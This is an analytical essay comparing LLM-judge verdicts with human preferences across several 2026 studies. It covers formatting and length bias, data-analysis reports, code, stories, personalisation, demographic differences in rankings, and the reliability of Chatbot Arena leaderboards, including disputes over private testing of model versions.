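The two versions had the same content, so neither the judges nor the people could have caught an error that the other missed. The two people were close to evenly split between the versions and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Four of the five judges seem biased towards markdown, since these readers didn't share their strong preference for it. Llama's preference looks the mildest only because it often called a tie. When it picked a winner, it picked markdown 22 times out of 23.

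The 57% comes from only two people and has a margin of error of about 13 points, but it is still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. The bias could be smaller on some topics than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but Claude showed no overall preference for or against it in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may actually make technical answers easier to read. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people's preferences follow the same pattern.

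Length is harder to isolate, since longer answers often contain more. Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate length from content. In 50 pairs, one version had extra wording but no new facts, and in 25 pairs, one version was a good answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one at least 88% of the time. On the padded pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models usually preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. So the first three favour length itself, not just completeness. Nobody asked people about the padded pairs, so we don't know whether they would also prefer the longer versions.

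Other studies suggest that whether people share judges' preference for length depends on the task. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two news summaries about 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. People also favoured longer summaries in earlier research, and in *PRISM-X* they rewarded length about as much as GPT-4o did. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of length on researchers' votes across 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, while two of its four judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers.

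In the same votes, researchers and judges both favoured answers that cited more varied sources, but the judges did so more strongly. When an answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied than its rival's, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. Judges like these would usually favour the same answers as people on this feature, but would give it too much weight relative to other features.

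Answer length can also have very little effect on how closely LLM scores match human scores. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software projects, scores from human and LLM panels correlated at 0.92 or above for short, medium and long answers. Length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between the two panels' scores.

Correcting a judge for one feature at a time can be misleading, because the features tend to occur together. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) jointly estimated the effects of formatting, length and language on about 137,000 votes from a French public arena and found that many of these effects overlap. Voters who seem to prefer long answers may partly be responding to lists and headings.

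### Data analyses of users' own datasets

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, ran a naturalistic human evaluation of data analyses, which are much longer than chat answers. Users brought their own questions and datasets to a public website and chose one model, and the site added a second. Both models worked as agents, writing and running code to produce a full report. A typical analysis took 12 minutes and produced 13 pages and ten figures. The user compared the two reports and voted without knowing which model had made which. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

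| Model | Rating | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1858 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1725 | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1640 | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1604 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1481 | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1465 | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking | 1463 | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1438 | 43.4% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1411 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1400 | 38.9% |
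| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1350 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1164 | 14.5% |

The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model. First place is clear, since a 133-point lead means odds of about 2.15 to one of beating second place in a direct comparison, but fifth to eighth place are too close to rank reliably. The ranking also depends on how the site ran each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last, ran on a low reasoning setting, while the GPT-5.6 models ran on a high one.

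Sun and colleagues then gave 500 of the comparisons to three LLM judges. Each judge agreed with about two-thirds of the votes, but the judges' rankings of the models matched the human ranking less closely.

| Judge | Agreement with votes | Spearman's rho with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that replacing people with LLM judges would change the ranking. That is true with this many votes, but the correlations alone don't prove that the judges systematically favour different answers than people do. A rough calculation from the models' win rates and the number of comparisons suggests that a judge that matched 67% of the votes and made only random errors would average a rho of about 0.7 here. With only 12 models, such a judge could easily get 0.5 or 0.6 by chance.

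The features of the winning reports are better evidence of a difference in taste.

| Report chosen | People | Average of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| The one with more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| The one with more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| The one that finished sooner | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| The one whose agent used more tools | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| The one with more files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

People favoured figures and pages more strongly than the judges did, while the judges gave more credit for signs of thorough work, such as how often the agent ran code or used other tools. People and judges hardly differed in how often they chose the report with more words or more tables, and both usually preferred the slower analysis. However, these votes come only from users who waited for both reports. Users who gave up on an unfinished run after the other had ended usually did so within ten minutes.

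The 500 sampled comparisons may not be typical. In the sample, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the one with more pages 68.9% of the time. Across all 2,038 votes, those rates were 57.2% and 50.4%. Sampling error is very unlikely to produce differences this large, and Sun and colleagues don't explain them. The judges did choose differently from people on the sampled pairs, but the 13-point gap between judges and people for figures might be much smaller on the rest.

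The judges may have caught mistakes that users missed. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while people chose it 41% of the time. In one survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two judges explained that the other report properly handled subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Many people who ask an AI for a survival analysis wouldn't notice these problems.

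This suggests that people do miss errors, but the judges also decided which report was more correct. If they mistake formal caveats for correctness, the figures would look the same because the judges would be agreeing with themselves. Independent statisticians could settle this by checking the 37 pairs without seeing the verdicts. Users gave accuracy as a reason for 48% of the votes they explained, second only to completeness at 61%, so they may have valued accuracy but been unable to judge it.

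### The criteria behind developers' choices

Programmers are better placed to judge the code they ask for, since they have to use it. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices in three settings: code that an editor suggests as developers type, edits to code they have highlighted, and chat answers. Each setting had about 500 choices, all from developers' own work or questions.

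Their method, TRACE, looks for the criteria behind the disagreements:

1. Each judge picks the better of the two answers.
2. A language model and three engineers describe how the answers in a sample of pairs differ, and a model merges their descriptions into a list of criteria.
3. GPT-5.1 marks which answer in each pair does better on each criterion.
4. One regression estimates how much weight the developers gave each criterion, and separate regressions do the same for each judge.

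Judges and developers weighted eight criteria significantly differently. For suggested code, judges gave more weight than developers to logical correctness and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. In chat, judges gave more weight to explaining the code and less to details specific to the developer's problem.

In one example, the developer chose a completion that spelled out the first case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict chose a more compact version. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on context the judges lack, such as a team's conventions. If so, even a better judge would get some comparisons wrong without that context. The criteria also rely on GPT-5.1's definition of clarity, which may differ from the developers'.

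The best judges agreed with developers 68% of the time on suggested code, 56% on edits and 67% in chat, where guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and some judges often changed theirs. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, scored the 67% in chat, but only about 36% of its chat verdicts were valid and stayed the same after the swap. The judges are mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

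Part of the disagreement comes from variation among people. When other annotators looked at 30 examples from each setting, their majority choice matched the developer's 83% of the time on suggested code, 67% on edits and 70% in chat. In chat, the best judge matched the developer about as often as the annotators' majority did, at least when its verdict was consistent. The judge has more room to improve on suggested code, although 30 examples give a margin of error of around 15 points. The suggested-code set is also unusual because Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer chose the second suggestion, in case some people had accepted the first without reading further.

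Developers using chat preferred shorter explanations than the judges did, while *DSArena*'s users chose longer reports more often than its judges did. The same correction for length would therefore help in one setting and hurt in the other.

### Stories that readers can't agree on

Fiction has no correct answer that a reader could miss. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair shared a premise, and one came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before it answers. The students judged authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, then chose the story they preferred overall.

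The LLM judge combined five set-ups of Llama and Qwen models, which were instructed to rate from the perspectives of several personas. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities, and the story with the higher average won.

| Reasoning model against the other model | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
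| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

An accurate judge could produce the gap between 98% and 55% in the GPT results, so the gap isn't clear proof of bias. The 55% counts individual votes. If 60% of readers would prefer GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always matched the majority would choose GPT-5 every time.

The judge's choices are harder to defend in the DeepSeek pairs. Most readers' votes went to DeepSeek-V3, but the judge chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and agreed with the readers in only 30% of them. The readers' preference for V3 is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for R1's share of the votes runs from 27% to 58%.

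The researchers tested several surface explanations for the judge's preference:

- **Sentence length.** The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. Readers tended to share this taste. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so it can't explain the judge's preference for R1.
- **Story length.** R1's stories were 95 words longer than V3's, while GPT-5's were 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The judge favoured both reasoning models, so a simple taste for longer or shorter stories can't be the whole explanation.
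- **Familiarity.** A judge might like text similar to what it would write itself. The researchers measured how surprising each story was to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judge's models, and the reasoning model's story was the more surprising one in all 60 pairs. This is the opposite of what familiarity would predict.

In each of the five set-ups, the judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in at least 87% of decisive comparisons, so the result did not come from one faulty set-up. The judge may give more credit than readers do for a quality the researchers couldn't measure, such as polish or how openly a story states its emotions.

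The gap probably isn't mainly due to the difference between scoring stories separately and choosing between two. When readers compared the stories on the five individual qualities, they chose the reasoning model only 58% of the time.

Two readers agreed on their overall preference 51.9% of the time, barely more often than if they had guessed. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste, because most readers were individually consistent about which quality guided their choices. One reader preferred the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another 37%. The researchers also point out that all seven readers agreed on three pairs of stories, but this is weaker evidence, since random choices would produce about one unanimous pair in 60.

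A developer would have had good reason to trust this judge. On 97 older stories, some by people and others by models from 2023, its scores correlated at 0.644 with the average human ratings. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same stories to choose the best set-up for each quality. Even so, the judge did well, since the average human ratings had a reliability of about 0.60, which would limit any judge's correlation to roughly 0.77. But the older stories varied widely in quality, so this test couldn't show how the judge would behave on pairs as close in quality as the new ones.

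### Personalised answers

Persona-based sweeps assume that a judge can tell when an answer suits someone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested this by splitting personalisation into three stages and having the same three paid crowdworkers check each one.

In the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting facts about people from their past conversations, which is also a way to build a persona from a real user. The workers checked 1,983 of these facts, from 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones. The share of facts they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real users. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as recording that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation. Llama also treated details in a fictional cover letter as facts about the user. When a small classifier trained on the workers'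 judgements sent doubtful facts back to the model for revision, the workers' acceptance rate in a test on 250 facts rose from 58% to over 90%.

The second stage tested whether models can identify when a fact matters. The workers and five language models saw about 4,000 combinations of a fact and a new request, and judged whether the fact should affect the answer. The workers answered yes about 20% of the time, and the models 40% to 60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.43 between workers, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a worker and a model.

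Much of this disagreement is about how relevant a fact must be to count. If a person says yes to 20% of the facts and a model to 50%, their kappa can't exceed 0.40, even if the model includes every fact the person chose. The models included 82% to 98% of the facts that most workers considered relevant, along with many others. The instructions may have encouraged this by defining a fact as relevant if it would affect the answer in any way. Someone's creativity could affect an explanation of musical scales, but most people wouldn't want it to. The models may have taken the definition literally while the workers used a more sensible one. Further training on the workers' judgements made a small Qwen model much more selective, and the share of its chosen facts that the workers also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%.

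In the third stage, each of the five models wrote a generic answer and a personalised one, using only facts that most workers had marked as relevant. For each fact, the workers and the same five models then compared the two answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalised).

| Who judged | Average rating | Spearman's rho with the workers' average |
|---|---|---|
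| Workers | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Counting ties, the workers rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was slightly above the neutral 3, so personalising helped a little overall. Every LLM judge rated the personalised answers more highly than the workers did. But a generous judge can still track the workers' ratings, since Llama was by far the most generous and its ratings had the highest correlation with theirs.

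Generous scoring alone needn't change a ranking, but rewarding answers that explicitly mention a fact about the user could. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to such answers, for instance those that opened with "Given your interest in machine learning". The workers' ratings differed by only 0.03 points, while Claude rated these answers 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges (rho = 0.90), although this correlation covers only five models. In a persona-based sweep, a judge with this preference could favour a model for repeating the persona's details, whether or not the answer suited that person better.

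This comparison is less controlled than the markdown one, because answers that mention a fact may differ in other ways too. But it uses the same test of bias, and the workers and judges had the same task, so the gap can't come from asking them different questions.

The correlations are low partly because the workers disagreed. Their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. By the usual formula for noisy ratings, another worker's ratings would correlate with the three workers' average at about 0.44, and a perfect predictor's would reach about 0.77. The best judges therefore scored not far below another worker, but well below a perfect predictor.

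Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the workers' ratings, hoping to build a better judge, but these reached a correlation of only about 0.3, no better than the strongest general-purpose judges. The reward models were small and the workers had rated only 367 combinations of an answer pair and a fact, so a larger attempt might do better. But more of these ratings would still only train a model to predict what three strangers think would suit someone else. The requests came from a separate dataset, and none of the people whose conversations supplied the facts saw the answers. Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should judge whether an answer suits them.

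## How the choice of people and setting changes the human ranking

Even when everyone judges answers to their own questions, different users can rank the same models differently, and so can the same users under different conditions. A persona-based ranking that disagrees with one human study might therefore have agreed with another. Before attributing a disagreement to the judge or the personas, a developer needs to know how much the human ranking depends on who voted and what they knew.

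### HUMAINE: 28 models and 22 groups of people

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models for a project called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants and supplied those in this study. The company gains if developers decide they need more varied samples of people, though it has published the data for others to check.

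Each participant chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at the same time. After at least three turns, they chose the better model or called a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The researchers recruited people in 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom.

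A Bradley-Terry model with two additions, one for ties and one for groups, turned the answers into rankings:

1. Each model has a base strength on each question, and each age, ethnic and political group adds to it or subtracts from it. For a 60-year-old Black Labour voter, the model's strength is its base plus three adjustments, scaled down so that together they count about as much as one would alone.
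2. The difference between two models' strengths, η, sets the chances of a win, a loss and a tie.
3. The program estimates all the adjustments together and pulls them toward zero unless the votes consistently support them. This makes it harder for luck in a small group to pass for a difference in taste.
4. The researchers average the adjustments using each group's share of the census population, so the final ranking describes the two countries' populations rather than the mix of people who took part.

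The formulas for the second step are

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν is larger for questions on which people often call a tie.

The census step can change which model wins even when the votes stay the same. Suppose model A is 0.3 stronger than model B with people under 35, equal with people aged 35 to 55, and 0.3 weaker with people over 55. If the population is split 30%, 30% and 40% between these groups, from youngest to oldest, A is 0.03 behind overall. If 70% are under 35 and 10% are over 55, A is 0.18 ahead. The users of a public voting site could easily differ from the census by that much.

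Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was a clear second, followed by a close group of Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

### Why age matters, and what it might stand for

A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium had one of the largest shifts. In the United States, it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among people over 55, and in the United Kingdom it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

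Sampling error makes some differences between the groups' rankings inevitable. Each group made roughly 2,000 comparisons, and a typical model took part in about 140 of them, so its win rate is uncertain by about four points. That is enough to move a model a place or two where many models have similar scores. But the ethnic and political groups were about the same size as the age groups, and their rankings moved about half as much, so sampling error is a poor explanation for why rankings differ more by age.

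It is less clear that older people have different tastes. Participants chose their own topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic. If older people asked more about health, say, and one model is better on health, then age would appear to matter even if everyone judged answers the same way. Education and experience with AI might also differ between age groups, and the study didn't sample by either. Telling an LLM judge that it is 65 can reproduce only a difference in judgement, so a persona-based sweep would also need the questions that 65-year-olds ask to reproduce a difference in topics.

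Census weighting corrects the proportions of each group in the sample, but it can't make the people within each group representative. For example, the over-55s who sign up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than other people their age.

### When people see no difference

Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner and 65% of the time when judging trust and safety. For communication style, they called a tie 17–20% of the time, depending on age. For task performance, the youngest participants did so 32% of the time and the oldest 39%.

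Under the formula, a model can have the same modest advantage (η = 0.3) on two questions but tie far more often on one. On the overall-winner question, where ν is 0.22, it wins 58% of comparisons, loses 32% and ties 10%. On the trust and safety question, where ν is 3.7, it wins 23%, loses 13% and ties 64%. Excluding ties, its odds of winning are the same on both, but the second question needs about two and a half times as many comparisons to estimate the ranking as precisely.

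Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversation rarely tests safety. The second explanation seems likely to matter, since 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and someone asking about a recipe learns little about a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities in scenarios designed to bring them up. An LLM judge that must name a winner on trust for every pair would still produce a full ranking, but most of its verdicts would not match any difference that people noticed.

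The order of models also depended on the question people were asked. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on communication style, while Magistral Medium was second on smooth conversation and twelfth on trust and safety. (The paper places Gemini first on communication style in one passage and DeepSeek first in another.) The ranking from a sweep whose judge picks the more capable answer shouldn't be expected to match people's overall favourites.

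### Does each person have their own ranking?

A group's ranking may hide differences between its members. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for individual Chatbot Arena users. They used an early public release of votes from 13,383 users, 115 of whom had voted at least 25 times. For each of these 115 users, they ranked the models that the person had seen and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes.

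Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each person, using two methods. Bradley-Terry fits all of a person's votes at once. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves points from loser to winner after each vote. The mean Spearman correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and 0.43 with Elo. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

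The two figures come from the same votes by the same people, so they can't both measure how unusual those people's tastes are. The researchers argue that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo probably smooths each person's ranking toward the aggregate. But as they describe the procedure, a person's Elo ratings start equal and use only that person's votes. Starting equal can keep the ratings closer together, but it can't move them toward other people's order. The correlation of 0.43 therefore means that individual votes carry a good deal of information about the overall ranking that the Bradley-Terry fit lost.

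Bradley-Terry rankings are known to be unreliable with so few votes. With 20 models and 30 votes, each model appears about three times, and even an average one will win all three or lose all three a quarter of the time. The best-fitting strength for a model that always wins is infinite, so the order among such models can be arbitrary. Still, a model that won every time should rank near the top by either method, so a correlation as low as 0.04 is surprising. It seems more likely to come from a problem in fitting such sparse data than from people's tastes, though the published results don't settle it.

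Even people with perfectly average tastes could produce a correlation close to the 0.43 reported, because each person cast few votes. The participants averaged 59 questions each, or about six per model, which leaves each win rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points. If the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 points on Arena's scale, and a person agrees exactly with the average user, then by the usual formula for noisy scores that person's ranking would correlate with the overall one at only about 0.57 after 59 votes and 0.41 after 25.

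Gârbacea and colleagues checked their averages by resampling the 115 users and testing whether the correlations differed from zero. These checks show that the averages would be similar with other active users, but not whether one person's ranking would be the same if it were based on other votes from that person. To test that, the researchers could split each person's votes at random, rank the models from each half, and correlate the two rankings. They report no such test, and it might not have helped much. Under the assumptions above, the rankings from two halves of a set of 59 votes would correlate at only about 0.2, even for someone whose tastes never changed. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take nearly 1,000 votes from one person.

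This study doesn't show how much people differ in which models they prefer, though they surely do differ, as the age groups in HUMAINE suggest. A neural network predicted people's ratings of the models from the topics and style of their questions, with 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than a guess based on the average user. Pure noise wouldn't be predictable in this way. But the researchers trained the network on 97 people, with 778 numbers describing each, and chose its design by how well it did on the same 18 people they used for the final test, so the result doesn't answer the objection.

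### What choosing a model for each request would be worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, ask how much people would gain if a platform picked the model or answer that suited each of them. They used 128,317 English-language battles from Arena, covering 105 models, to estimate what users value. Their statistical model includes the answer's accuracy as scored by an LLM judge, 13 features such as length and tables, the kind of request, and how much users vary in their tastes.

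Accuracy mattered most, especially at the bottom of the scale. An answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy would beat an otherwise identical answer scored 3 about 73% of the time, but an answer scored 10 would beat one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Tastes in style varied widely. The average user slightly preferred an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% of users preferred the same answer without one.

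The researchers then simulated 1,000 users with different tastes and gave them ten models' answers to 4,916 real Arena requests. They compared several ways of choosing an answer against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models on average.

| What the platform knows | What it chooses from | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Ten models' finished answers | 54% |
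| The request and the user's tastes | Ten models' finished answers | 65% |
| The request and the user's tastes | Ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% |
| The user's tastes | Ten models, before they answer | 55% |
| The request | Ten models, before they answer | 50% |
| The request and 40 of the user's past choices | Ten models, before they answer | 54% |

Information about the user helped more than information about the request. But much of the benefit came from having ten answers to choose from, even if one model wrote them all. Choosing among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about two-thirds of the gain in estimated satisfaction that came from choosing among ten different models' answers. Choosing a model before it answers gains far less, but a platform that generates only one answer can still do well by telling the model what the user likes. On 100 of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro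 with such instructions had a predicted win rate of 68%, compared with 65% for choosing among ten models' finished answers. Picking a model to suit the user and then instructing it raised the figure to 72%. Links accounted for about two-fifths of the gain from instructing Gemini, and a link raises the estimates whether or not it works.

The fourth row is the most useful for someone relying on a single ranking. For 53% of the simulated users, the best model differed from the average user's best. Giving every user their own best model raised the win rate only to 55%, or to about 59% among the users who switched. A ranking can therefore put the wrong model first for most users and still do them little harm, because the models near the top are close substitutes.

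All these figures come from the estimated preferences, and no real user judged the chosen answers. Fradkin and colleagues also treated every battle as if it came from a different person, so they inferred variety in taste from how predictable the votes were. If half of users love tables and half hate them, a table in one answer makes the vote harder to predict from everything else. The same would happen if each person wanted a table on some days and not on others. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these cases. This matters because the value of learning a user's tastes depends on how long those tastes last. Telling the cases apart, like ranking models for individuals, needs many votes from the same people over a longer time.

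### Telling people what to expect

People in HUMAINE and on Arena don't know which models they are comparing until they have voted. Most people using a chatbot know which model it is and have usually heard something about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this knowledge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by misinforming people about the model they were using.

The experiment had 162 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, after seeing a page that introduced a model from the same company. The page described the model they actually got for a third of participants, a stronger model for another third, such as GPT-5 for someone using GPT-3.5, and a weaker model for the rest. Participants then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying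 for a sales job, and invent funny phrases for sets of letters.

Before using the model, people who expected a strong one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weak one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The paper's main tests cover the first ratings and how much they changed, so the evidence is stronger for the description's effect on first impressions than for the size of the effect that remained after use.

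The true strength of the model affected the quality of the finished work, but the description had no detectable effect. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another's. That much noise could hide a small effect. The quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it were much better predictors.

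Expectations also changed what people typed. On the letters task, people who thought they had a strong model sent more, shorter messages than people who thought they had a weak one. So if users knew the models' names, even a perfect judge of the finished conversations would be comparing the models on different inputs.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself", but that goes too far for Arena, where voters choose between two unnamed models. The study's participants each rated a single model whose name they believed they knew. The researchers say it is still an open question how much hiding the names helps, since users may recognise a model from its answers. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys inside a product. If a sweep disagrees with such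 a survey, the models' reputations may be the cause, since an LLM judge reading unlabelled answers doesn't take them into account.

### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can depend on very few votes, even when voters can't see the models' names. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and fits the ranking again to confirm the change. This is much faster than trying every possible pair of votes.

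Both models were versions of GPT-4. The second-placed version had lost one battle to a model ranked 43rd and another to a model ranked 45th. Removing those two losses moved it to first place. The researchers applied the same test to other data.

| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
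| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Neither the rankings from LLM judges nor those from people were consistently more fragile. When two competitors are almost level, a few upsets decide who comes first, even in basketball, where games clearly measure something real.

The researchers suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. Wider gaps between its models could also contribute, since it has only six. A sweep that put those two versions of GPT-4 in the opposite order wouldn't have made a meaningful mistake. But losing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking, and the result isn't evidence that Arena fails to separate strong models from weak ones.

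### Private testing on Arena

A more serious complaint is that some companies could choose which of their results the public saw. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

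The objection is that every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit ordinary noise by keeping the higher score. The main disagreement is over the size of this advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions vary. Arena estimated the advantage at about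 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

Both sides can be roughly right because they are measuring different things. After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to Arena's figure. But versions of a model usually aren't equally good. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be nearly 40 points above the average version, and new votes won't reduce that advantage.

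Arena regards the second kind of gain as legitimate, since testing helped the developer find a better model. Whether that model is also better for other people depends on how closely they resemble Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data greatly improved its results on Arena-Hard but had limited benefits on other tasks. This is only indirect evidence about human voters, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM as its judge.

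In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry. An automated persona-based ranking that used the public version could have differed from Arena's simply because it tested a different model.

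Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to enter dozens of versions and hide all but the best. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models tested anonymously before release have carried a "preliminary" tag since September 2025, until they collect enough new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private versions and lets developers withdraw them. The tag addresses scores that were high by luck, but the version released to the public still depends on voters' tastes.
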